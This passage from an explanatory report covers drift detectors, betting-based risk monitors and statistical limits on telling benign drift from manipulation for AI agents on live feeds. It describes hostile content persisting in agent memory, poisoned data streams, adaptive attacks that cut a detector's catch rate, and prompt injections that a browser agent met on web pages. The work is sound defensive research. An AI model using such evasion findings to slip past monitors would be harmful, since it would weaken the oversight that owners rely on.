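There is less direct evidence that making notes expire helps. Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't recognise and to consider clearing the rest after clicking a questionable link, but reports no test of this advice. If the passport note had expired after a week, the agent would have had to look up the closing time again. But dating each note wouldn't be enough if the agent kept writing new notes based on old ones, because each new note would repeat the mistake under a new date.

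Rollback, which restores the memory to an earlier state, has the same problem if it removes only the original note. Yang and colleagues traced the source of hostile content that reappeared. Depending on the memory system, 18–40% of the tasks that retrieved it drew on a later copy or rewritten note, sometimes alongside the original. For attacks tailored to the memory system, the range was 37–63%. Restoring everything to the day before the mistake would remove the copies too, but would also discard every genuine note since then.

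*MemDoctor* offers some evidence that targeted repair can work. When the model was told its answer was wrong and had up to five rounds to investigate, it found the faulty stage in 67% of 247 failures and recovered the right answer in 62%. But in the passport example, nobody would tell the agent its answer was wrong unless the user happened to notice the office still open at 5.

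## How do drift detectors work, and what do they guarantee?

Benign drift, which involves no attacker, can make a good model wrong. Electricity prices in New South Wales, Australia, are a standard example. Between 1996 and 1998 the market grew to include neighbouring areas, surplus power could move between them, and extreme prices became milder. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues trained models on these data to predict how the price would compare with its average over the previous 24 hours. A model trained on all the earlier records was wrong for 23.5% of the 336 half-hour periods in the final week, while one trained only on about the last ten weeks was wrong for 19.9%. Including the older data therefore led to about 12 more mistakes.

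Discarding old data doesn't always help. A model trained on the last year of records got 24.7% wrong, slightly worse than the one trained on everything.

A model can also adapt too quickly and follow noise. Suppose the thermostat's readings have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 2 degrees around the true temperature. If its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each reading, it is typically off by about 0.5 degrees, compared with about 1.2 degrees if it moves halfway. But after a real change of 10 degrees, the slower estimate takes about 22 readings to come within a degree of the new temperature, while the faster one takes only four.

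The right balance depends on how often the world changes, and the owner may not find that out until much later, because the correct answers, or labels, often arrive late. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of online shops, where notices of returned orders are sparse and moderators' decisions can be slow. The model may be getting worse in the meantime without anyone noticing.

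Drift detectors can also look for changes in the data instead of counting mistakes. Pullu and colleagues planted artificial drift in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and compared five statistical tests. The best one detected 80.4% of strong changes, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. A common test that checks each column separately flagged everything, changed or not, because some columns acted like ID numbers and always differed between the old and new samples. Neither of the two leading tests was reliable when the planted drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the answers.

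A test that checks only the inputs can also miss real drift, in which the right answers change but the inputs may look the same.

### Three classic detectors

Gama and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004. It tracks a model's error rate. If a share p of the first n items were wrong, the standard deviation of that share is:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM adds s to p after every item and remembers the values of p and s from the moment when the total was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min. It then uses two thresholds:

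warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

After a warning, DDM starts collecting new items. If the total reaches the drift threshold, DDM discards the old model and trains a new one on the collected items. If the total falls again first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the model.

Suppose a model's best record is an error rate of 0.10 over 400 items. Its standard deviation is then 0.015, so the warning threshold is 0.130 and the drift threshold is 0.145. The table shows two possible situations after 1,000 items.

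| Items | Error rate, p | Standard deviation, s | p + s | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.115 | Best so far |
| 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.011 | 0.141 | Warning |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.011 | 0.151 | Drift |

The model's recent error rate is higher than these averages. It made 40 errors in the first 400 items and 130 in the first 1,000, so it made 90 in the last 600, a rate of 15%. The averaging also delays the alarm after a long period of good performance. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, DDM typically declares drift about 180 items later when the jump comes after 400 items, but about 640 items later when it comes after 10,000.

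In Gama and colleagues' tests, DDM helped most when the change was sudden. On one artificial stream with sudden changes, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On a stream with gradual changes, it cut the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although it nearly halved the errors of another type of model. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, which contained no drift.

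ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids comparing new data with a fixed record. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values, which can be errors (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) or any other measurement between 0 and 1. As new values arrive, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the oldest data and checks again. The limit is:

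limit = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/α))

n is the size of the whole window, and α is the false-alarm probability the owner accepts at each check. With α at 0.05 and a window of 1,000 values split in half, the averages have to differ by about 0.15. With 10,000 values, a difference of about 0.05 is enough. ADWIN can therefore detect smaller changes as the window grows during stable periods. After a change, it shrinks the window to drop the old data.

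The Page–Hinkley test adds up small deviations until they amount to something. It grew out of a method for inspecting factory output that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each value x(t), it updates a running total:

G(t) = G(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − d

Here x̄(t) is the average so far, and d is a small allowance for harmless variation. While the data are stable, G tends to fall because each step subtracts d. If the values rise, G climbs, and the test raises an alarm when G is more than h above its lowest point.

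CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets d to 0.005 and h to 50 by default. If a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 items, each new item at first adds about 0.195 to the total, so the alarm comes about 260 items later. A larger d makes the test less sensitive to small shifts. Menelaus, another library, lets users test for changes in only one direction. This suits error rates, since users need a warning only when errors increase.

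### Why false alarms build up

DDM's two thresholds correspond to confidence levels of about 95% and 99%, but those levels apply to a single check, and DDM checks after every item. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 100 of them would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Successive checks share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it still grows as the stream continues. ADWIN's α also applies to each check, not to the whole stream.

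Existing detectors miss few real changes but still tend to have high false-positive rates (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023). If a false alarm triggers retraining, the system replaces a sound model with one that has learned from a small number of recent items.

### Betting that something has changed

A newer family of monitors limits false alarms no matter how often they check for drift. Each monitor simulates a betting game in which the player can expect to profit only if conditions have changed.

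Suppose the owner of a model will tolerate an error rate of 10%. A player starts with £1 and bets everything on each answer being wrong. A wrong answer wins 90p for every pound bet, and a right answer loses 10p. If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, the average gain is 0.1 × 90p − 0.9 × 10p, which is zero. The player loses on average if the model is wrong less often, and the money tends to grow if it is wrong more often. After 20 answers, the player has about 54p if two were wrong and £10.76 if six were.

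The monitor raises an alarm when the player reaches £10. As long as the error rate stays within the limit, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most one in ten, even if the game never ends. If more than a tenth of a large group of players reached £10 and stopped there, the group would average more than the £1 each player started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a general version of this game:

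W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + b(t) × (z(t) − ε))

W is the player's money, starting at 1. The loss z(t) measures how bad the latest answer was on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the highest average loss the owner will accept. The stake b(t) can change from item to item but may depend only on earlier results. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. In the example, b is 1 and both ε and α are 0.1.

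With a fixed stake, the player in the example slowly loses money while the model works well. If a problem starts late, the player has to win back those losses before triggering an alarm. If the error rate rises to 30% at the start, the player reaches £10 after about 20 answers. If it rises after 1,000 answers at 10%, reaching £10 typically takes about 280 more. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while past losses look acceptable. They can also base the stake on recent results alone, though this makes it easier for misleading evidence to trigger an alarm.

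They tested the method on three tasks: spotting images that didn't belong in a collection, classifying land use in satellite photographs from later years than the training data, and predicting wear in a naval gas turbine. They set both ε and α to 0.1 throughout. A simple running average of the losses tracked the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. The betting methods met their guarantee but took longer to detect real problems. Among the methods with a guarantee, the multiplying game described above detected problems fastest.

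The guarantee holds however the data change, which suits a live stream, but it requires the correct answer for each item to arrive before the next bet. It also limits only false alarms. If the risk stays too high, the monitor will eventually detect it, but an owner can't predict how long this will take without knowing how large the change is and when it will start.

### Monitoring text and images without answers

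A player can also bet on the content of the data without knowing the correct answers. Choosing what to bet on is hard because a stream of text can change in many ways. A monitor for one kind of change may miss the others, and covering them all may slow detection.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026), the monitor compares older and newer items before each new item arrives and updates its guess about what has changed, for example that more restaurant reviews now mention the atmosphere. It then bets based on the difference between the next item's score for that feature and the average score in a calibration set, a sample collected under normal conditions.

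The player also receives another £1 with every item, so a long quiet period doesn't count against a change that starts late. After t items of fair play, the player has received £t and can expect to hold no more than that. If the alarm sounds at £1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 items. On a feed with 200 items a day, that could mean a false alarm every five days. Unlike Timans and colleagues' monitor, which has a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm, this one will probably raise one eventually, and the owner chooses how rare false alarms are.

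Zhou and colleagues proved this guarantee only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The proof also assumes that items are independent and that all normal data come from one unchanging distribution. A news feed fits these assumptions poorly because one event produces many related stories and ordinary days differ from one another. The monitor might therefore raise more false alarms on a news feed than the guarantee allows.

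The researchers tested several versions on three datasets. In restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, they made yellow bills or white crowns more common. The third dataset came from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, which drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. It covered the 60 days before and after an update to the scribe's model.

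At the same false-alarm level, monitors that learned what to look for detected the changes faster than those with a fixed target. Even a fixed monitor given the true change in the reviews was slow, because the researchers' written description of that change matched the data poorly. A monitor using yes-or-no questions proposed by GPT-4.1 mini was fastest on the reviews. On the bird photographs, the fastest monitor combined these questions with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text or images. On the clinical notes, embeddings worked better than questions because the update had changed the notes' whole structure.

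The questions were still useful to the hospital's staff because they described what had changed. After the update, doctors less often had to reorganise a note or remove irrelevant material, and many rheumatologists, whose notes made up the dataset, said the notes had improved. The change the monitor correctly detected was therefore an improvement.

### Measuring harm when answers are scarce

To find out whether a system is getting worse, someone has to check at least some of its answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few answers checked against the truth with many that another model has judged. The other model may be wrong, so the monitor uses the properly checked answers to correct for its bias. In the simplest form:

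estimated error = A + (B − C)

A is the other model's estimate of the error rate on the large, unchecked set. B is the true error rate on the small, checked set, and C is the other model's estimate for that same set. If A is 12%, B is 15% and C is 10%, the other model underestimated the error rate on the checked set by 5 percentage points. Adding those 5 points to A gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

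Each estimate has a margin of uncertainty. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible value for the average error since launch exceeds the highest plausible value for the original error by more than an agreed tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the owner sets, however poor the other model is. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise and delays the alarm.

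The checked answers must be a random sample, however. If the owner checked only the answers that customers had complained about, B and C would cover a different set of questions from A, and the correction could be wrong. Random checking may be the hardest condition to meet for an agent on a live feed, because some outcomes become known quickly and others never do.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the monitor received one correct answer and 15 unchecked items at each step. The table shows when the true average error passed the permitted level and when each monitor raised its alarm.

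| Task | Limit passed | Checked answers only | Both kinds of answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Answering harder questions with a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

With the extra answers, the alarm came 30 to 40 steps sooner, but for the language model it was still about 220 steps late. At 16 items a step, the system would have handled about 3,500 questions in that time. The alarm came at step 509 on average when the weakest model in the comparison was the judge, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the judge. On the image task, a monitor that used no checked answers never raised an alarm during the test.

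Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch, so early successes can mask recent failures. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect lasting damage rather than brief lapses. They also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most tests, and a stricter limit would mean a longer delay.

### Changed data and worse results

A serious loss of performance can go unnoticed when the data changes only slightly. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied filters that detect abusive comments. They trained one filter on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. They trained another on a different collection and tested it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to challenge such filters.

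DriftGuard tracks several measures and raises an alarm if any of them passes its threshold. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Alarm threshold | 2017 comments | DynaHate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall difference in wording (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Change in share of comments attacking someone's identity | +0.5 points | +3.3 points | No data |
| Change in average predicted chance of abuse | +3 points | −0.1 points | +14.1 points |
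| Change in share of all comments that were abusive but missed | +0.5 points | +1.2 points | +13.1 points |

The wording measure stayed below its threshold both times. On the 2017 comments, the filter's predictions hardly changed either, so neither signal would have alerted the owner that more abuse was getting through. The direct measures of identity attacks and missed abuse did raise an alarm.

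The wording measure failed partly because of where Xin and colleagues set its threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would have caught the change in DynaHate, but not the one in the 2017 comments. They chose all the thresholds by hand, and DriftGuard has no false-alarm guarantee. In batches of 3,000 comments, the size used for the DynaHate filter, chance alone would raise the share of missed abuse by more than half a point about one time in eight. The measured increase of 13.1 points is far too large for chance to explain, but a live monitor with a half-point threshold would often raise false alarms.

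It would also need a source of correct labels, because the measure of missed abuse compares the filter's decisions with them. In these tests, the labels were available from the start. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live service could use delayed reviews or weaker signals, such as disagreement between models, but they didn't test this.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the filter on 800 comments, most of them chosen because the filter is likely to get them wrong. The retrained filter caught 87.8% of abusive comments in the 2017 data, up from 84.5%, and 85.2% in DynaHate, up from 71.1%. Retraining on a random but balanced sample appeared to help less, raising the shares to 85.0% and 81.7%. But that comparison is doubtful, because the published figures imply that about a third of the 2017 test comments were abusive for the randomly retrained filter and half for the other two, although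 all three should have been tested on the same comments.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these monitors identifies who or what caused a change. Their guarantees limit only the alarms raised when nothing has changed or when performance is still acceptable, so an alarm that an attacker triggers by changing the data counts as correct.

A description of the change can help someone investigate, but it can also mislead them. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model may identify something that merely changed at the same time as the real cause. In one of their bird tests, white crowns had become more common, and the model sometimes generated a question about whether the bird had a dark crown. Betting on that question worked well because dark crowns had become rarer, but their rarity was a consequence of the change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to interpret the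 alarm.

The cause of a detected change matters most when the system responds automatically. DDM trains its new model only on items that arrived after the warning. Those are the most useful data available if the market has really changed, but if someone has been poisoning the stream, the new model learns mainly from data that arrived during the attack, without the older data that could have corrected it.

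## Can statistics separate benign drift from manipulation?

A statistical test can separate benign drift from manipulation only if the two change the data it examines in different ways. Otherwise, telling them apart requires information from outside those data.

Suppose a cold store sends its temperature to an agent that orders repairs, and the readings rise from 4 to 7 degrees. The cooling may be failing, or someone may be altering the readings. If both causes produce the same readings, no test of those readings can tell them apart, so a monitor that flags 90% of the manipulated periods will also flag 90% of the genuine breakdowns.

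Often the two causes overlap only partly. A simple inequality then limits every possible test:

D − F ≤ TV

D is the share of manipulated periods that the test flags, and F is the share of benign periods that it flags (the false-positive rate). TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of manipulated and benign data. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

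For example, suppose genuine breakdowns raise the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees and manipulation raises it by 2 to 4, with every amount in each range equally likely. TV is 0.5. A monitor that flags rises above 3 degrees catches half of the manipulation with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 2 degrees catches all of it but also flags half of the breakdowns. No test based on the size of the rise can have a detection rate more than 50 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

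Collecting more readings helps if the two causes differ even slightly, because small differences add up, but not if they produce identical data. A defender therefore has to assume that manipulation differs from real change in some measurable way, or get information from outside the stream. In the cold store, a separate thermometer that the attacker can't reach would probably settle the question.

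### The same shift from two honest causes

The problem exists even when nobody is trying to mislead the system. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel, based partly on how active they have been. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users with their listening records and enters zeros instead, though those users are as likely to stay as before.

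Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's performance without knowing who had cancelled. One method assumed that the users had changed, and another that the records had. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and falsely predicted cancellations.

| What really changed | Assuming users changed | Assuming records changed | Assuming nothing changed |
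|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users became less active | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Half of the activity records became zeros | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than if the method had ignored the shift. One could identify the cause from a log showing that the software had failed to match users with their records, but the activity data would not include that log.

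### Detectors designed for adversarial drift

Some detectors assume that attackers behave differently from other sources of drift. Sethi and Kantardzic introduced an early one, Predict-Detect, in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018). They treat adversarial drift as a reaction to the defender's own model, whereas benign drift, such as a change in the weather or a new tax, happens regardless of the model. Predict-Detect uses a group of models to signal hostile activity without needing a correct label for every item. They also extended it to streams in which one kind of item is rare, by choosing which suspicious items a person should label.

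They believed their work was the first to address adversarial drift in streams directly. No standard collection of real attacks existed to test it on, so they built a simulator that adds adversarial drift to real datasets.

RRBM-DD, a drift detector from 2022, is meant to follow real drift while ignoring poisoned data. Its designers distinguish between two kinds of poisoning. An attacker may corrupt single items, for example by mislabeling individual emails, which can slow a spam filter's response to a real change or make the filter fit noise. An attacker may also insert a false concept, which is a group of items that consistently support the same false rule. A false concept can look like a real change and cause a false alarm, or it can hide a real one.

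RRBM-DD is short for robust restricted Boltzmann machine for drift detection. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network that compresses each item and then tries to rebuild it. After learning from normal data, it rebuilds familiar items more accurately than unfamiliar ones. For one item, the error is:

R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

Here xᵢ are the item's features, yₖ is 1 for its labelled class and 0 for every other class, and the marks above the letters indicate rebuilt values. For an item with two features and two possible classes, the error is 0.2 if all four rebuilt values are off by 0.1, and 0.8 if they are all off by 0.4.

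The detector averages these errors over each small batch and calculates whether the recent averages are rising or falling. It then tests whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Poisoned items could corrupt the detector too, because it keeps learning from the stream. The designers therefore limit the influence of items that differ greatly from the core of their class. They also add a noise model that can switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

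The designers expect a real change to become more common as the stream continues, and attacks to come in bursts and make up a small share of the data. This is often reasonable, but a real change can start small. In the café whose customers take 100 days to switch from cash to cards, only one payment in 20 is by card on day 5. A long attack campaign would also break the assumption, because the attacks would persist as a real change does.

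### How well RRBM-DD resisted poison

The designers compared RRBM-DD with five older detectors, including two descendants of DDM. They used 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million items. Six were artificial, and six came from real sources such as particle physics, protein research, office sensors and network security. In every test, the classifier was a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and the detector determined when it adapted.

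In one set of tests, the designers gave 5–25% of items a wrong label at random. In another, they inserted false concepts that made up no more than 2.5% of any stream. They measured the damage with a score called relative loss of robustness:

RLR = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀

M₀ is the classifier's accuracy on clean data, and Mₗ is its accuracy at poisoning level l. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.25. The designers combined the scores from five levels of poisoning.

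By this formula, a lower score is better, but the published scores appear to run the other way, because RRBM-DD has the highest scores and the designers rank it best. The scores make sense if they show roughly how much accuracy the classifier kept rather than lost. The table gives averages over the 12 streams, with higher scores read as better.

| Poison | Items with labels | Weakest older detector | Best older detector | RRBM-DD |
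|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single items | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Single items | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

RRBM-DD had the best score on every stream. With the older detectors, the classifier performed acceptably when 5% or 10% of single items were false, but its accuracy often approached random guessing at higher levels. False concepts did more damage even though they made up a smaller share of the data, and they eventually pushed accuracy below random guessing with every older detector. These detectors calculate averages and error rates directly from the data, so poisoned items distort the figures they use to detect drift.

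Without its two protections, RRBM-DD was only slightly better than the older detectors. One protection, which limits the influence of unusual items, helped most against single false items. The other, a noise model, helped most against false concepts.

These results show that a detector can protect a classifier from some kinds of poisoned data. They don't show that RRBM-DD can determine whether a particular change was hostile, because the designers measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector identified the cause correctly. The designers also created all the poisoned data themselves, and no attacker revised it in response to RRBM-DD.

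A mathematical analysis has shown that some drift escapes commonly used detectors. Researchers who tested malware drift detectors under attack in 2026 also reported negative results.

### A near-perfect result on images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) reports much better separation for one kind of manipulation, adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. USAD compares a batch of new images with a set of known clean images, using the classifier's internal features.

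It relies on two statistics. Variance discrepancy, or VD, compares how widely the features are spread:

VD = (V_clean − V_new)²

V is the spread of the features in each set. Adversarial images often fall outside the normal range of clean ones, which changes the spread. The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how the features respond when the software adds random noise to each image. Adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their features should be less stable under noise.

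To decide whether a difference is large enough for an alarm, USAD pools the clean and new images and splits them at random many times. If 3 of 99 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the real split is among the 4 largest of 100, and USAD would raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. If the new images come from the same distribution as the clean set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

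This guarantee doesn't cover benign drift. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested VD and PCD separately on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs similar to the classifier's training images. At the usual threshold, VD flagged 9.75% of these harmless batches and PCD flagged 7.77%, both above the intended 5%. Both caught every batch of adversarial images.

The researchers then raised the thresholds until each statistic flagged only 1% of the harmless batches. VD still caught 99.93% of the adversarial batches and PCD caught 99.57%, so both statistics clearly separated manipulation from ordinary change in this test.

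However, Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same harmless photographs on which they measured false alarms. They tested only one benign shift, and a different one, such as new lighting or a new camera, might produce more false alarms. Every image in their adversarial batches was also adversarial, so the batches did not mix manipulated and ordinary images.

Detection is much harder when most of a batch is clean. The next table shows how often the combined USAD test raised an alarm in a separate experiment with 100 clean reference images and a 5% false-alarm level.

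| Adversarial share | 50 new images | 200 new images | 1,000 new images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% (none adversarial) | 6.1% | 6.7% |

With 10 adversarial images among 1,000, USAD raised an alarm barely more often than it would be expected to on clean data. Halving the adversarial share means that the test needs about four times as much data to be equally reliable. The relevant amount of data depends on both sets:

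N = nm / (n + m)

Here n is the number of clean reference images and m is the number of new ones. With 100 reference images, N is about 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000. N stays below 100 however many new images arrive, so the owner also needs a larger clean set.

Attacks adapted to the detector were harder to catch. With only 10 images in a batch, one such attack cut VD's detection rate from 100% to 18.6% and the combined test's from 100% to 81.8%. With 30 or more images, the combined test still caught every batch. Against another adaptive attack, it caught only 44.8% of batches, even with 50 images in each. The benign-shift test didn't include an adaptive attacker, so the rates of 99.57% and 99.93% don't show how well benign shift can be separated from an adaptive attack.

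### Why this doesn't carry over to false news

USAD works because making an adversarial image leaves side effects in the classifier's features. A plausible false report may not leave any. The same sentence, "The company has recalled 40,000 cars", can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, because its truth depends on what happened at the company, which isn't in the text.

An adversarial image also exploits a classifier's mistake about what the image shows, whereas an agent that acts on a false report is working normally. The agent's internal features may contain nothing unusual for a test like USAD to find. Zhou and colleagues tested images and video, not news, so their results provide no evidence that the method can detect lies.

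Batches are a poor fit for news too, because a single false headline would make up a tiny share of a batch. Even if a test flagged the batch, someone would still have to find the false item. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the items by how much each contributes to the alarm, but their guarantee covers only the batch as a whole.

Slow changes cause a different problem. A news feed gradually picks up new companies, topics and phrases, so an old reference set resembles current news less and less, even if every report is true. USAD would then raise alarms about ordinary change. The owner could replace the reference set with recent items, but would first need to know that those items were clean. USAD can't show that, because it relies on the reference set already being trustworthy.

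Many owners couldn't run USAD anyway, because it needs the model's internal features, and a commercial model used through a public service usually returns only its answers.

### Diagnosing the type of change

Some systems are designed to identify what kind of change has occurred. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a drift detector with a model that can describe images. A fixed vision model turns each new batch into features and compares them with those of recent images. The detector adds up drops in similarity until they pass a threshold, much as the Page–Hinkley test adds up errors.

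After an alarm, a second model, usually Qwen3.6-Flash from Alibaba, examines the images that differ most from the recent ones. It chooses among a new class of object, a new domain (such as drawings instead of photographs), corrupted images, and noise or a false alarm. The learning system then learns most aggressively from a new class and more moderately from a new domain, and it leaves half of the corrupted images out of its stored examples.

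Yuan and colleagues tested this on a stream with nine known changes: four new sets of classes, three changes of domain and two periods of corruption. The detector found all nine. A learning system that adjusted to the type of change averaged 82.14% accuracy over the stream, compared with 80.51% for the same system without LargeMonitor. At the end of the stream, the gap was only 0.18 percentage points.

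Yuan and colleagues planned to measure how often the diagnosis was right, but they give only an example and no overall rate. They also call the improved learning system an "oracle", which usually means it received the correct answers, so the gain may not depend on the model's own diagnoses.

Gradual changes were harder to detect. In a test where the objects stayed the same but their surroundings changed, only the largest vision model, with 6.7 billion parameters, found every change without delay.

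LargeMonitor has no category for manipulation. If someone staged a convincing change of scene, "new domain" would be an accurate label, but it wouldn't show who had caused the change or why. Adding a "manipulation" category wouldn't solve this if the model still received only the images. The type of change still matters for the response, because a system that mistakes corrupted images for a new class will adapt most strongly to data it should mostly ignore.

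### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with excellent detection rates can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an owner divides a little under a year of a stream into 100,000 five-minute periods, and someone manipulates the data in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of the manipulated periods and flags only 1% of the others would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

It therefore raises 95 correct alarms. It also raises false alarms in 1% of the remaining 99,900 periods, which adds 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The owner gets about three alarms a day, but a real one only about every four days.

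The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = Dr / (Dr + F(1 − r))

As before, D is the detection rate (here 0.95) and F is the false-positive rate (here 0.01). The share of manipulated periods, r, is 0.001 here.

Catching more attacks would hardly help. If the monitor caught all 100, the share of real alarms would still be only about 9%. Reducing the false-positive rate makes far more difference:

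| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 10 | 90% |

The same monitor would be much more useful on a stream under frequent attack. If someone had manipulated 10,000 of the 100,000 periods, 9,500 of the 10,400 alarms, or 91%, would be real. An owner therefore can't interpret an alarm without some idea of how common manipulation is, which is rarely known for a live feed.

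Additional evidence can also make alarms more reliable. Suppose the owner checks each of the original 1,094 alarms against a separate record, such as a log of who changed the data, and the record looks suspicious for 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. If the owner keeps only the alarms with suspicious records, about 86 real and 50 false ones remain, so 63% are real. However, the owner also dismisses nine or ten real attacks. The calculation assumes that the record is independent of the monitor. Another statistic calculated from the same stream might be wrong at the same times as the monitor.

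### How teams interpret alarms

People who run machine-learning systems already use outside information to interpret alarms. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants discussed faults and ordinary changes, not attacks, but their teams faced a similar problem. They could easily see that a measure had moved, but as one participant said, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

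Some teams compare groups of customers. A national holiday should affect sales in one country but not in others, and a marketing campaign may attract new customers without changing how existing ones behave. One team found that its model's predictions had shifted in every group, though in different ways. This suggested a fault inside the system, which the team traced to the failure of a service the model depended on.

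Others ask business analysts, who may know about a promotion or a supply problem that isn't in the model's data. A sudden rise in orders looks much less suspicious to someone who knows that a sale began that morning. The sales calendar is useful evidence because it comes from a different source than the orders.

Teams also combine signals. One team treats a shift as important only when several measures move together, such as when more values are missing from the data and the model's predictions change at the same time. A member of that team said this gives "a much cleaner signal". It can reduce false alarms about faults, but measures taken from the same data may all move together under an attack or a genuine change, so their agreement doesn't identify the cause.

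Much of this work still depends on people's memories and conversations. Software usually records when someone changes a setting, but teams reported that they did not automatically compare those records with the alarms. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false predictions to a change in how the system took in its source data. Only two of the seven groups described using diagrams of how data moved through their systems. None of the participants used the more advanced methods researchers have proposed for recording outside events and linking them to drift.

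This approach has two weaknesses for agents on live feeds. An analyst may take hours to explain a shift, which is too slow for a trading agent. The explanation may also rely on the same source that misled the agent. For example, an analyst who explains an unusual price by citing the same false report adds no new evidence.

Even correctly explaining a change in the data may not be enough to decide whether the model should learn from it. One participant described a model that adapted to a temporary event in its training data, then performed worse when the event ended. The event was real and nobody had manipulated the data, but the team would have been better off if the model had ignored it.

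## Can an agent check whether a single item is genuine?

An agent often has to act on a headline or web page long before a stream-level monitor has enough data to raise an alarm. Checking a single item means detecting both instructions aimed at the agent and false reports. Instructions are easier to detect because they have to appear somewhere in what the agent reads, while a false report may contain no sign that it is false.

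### Detecting orders on web pages

Most tests of injection detectors use attacks that researchers wrote themselves. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used real attacks that a working browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026.

The researchers started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had picked out. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and only 5.3% of the pages got the required four votes out of six. Another model then rewrote the text around each injection to remove private information, leaving the injection unchanged. The researchers also made a clean copy of each page, identical except for the injection. Together with pages from an earlier benchmark, this produced 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain real injections.

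The clean copies prevent a detector from scoring well for the wrong reason. If the hostile pages came from forums and the clean ones from newspapers, for example, a detector could do well just by recognising forum pages.

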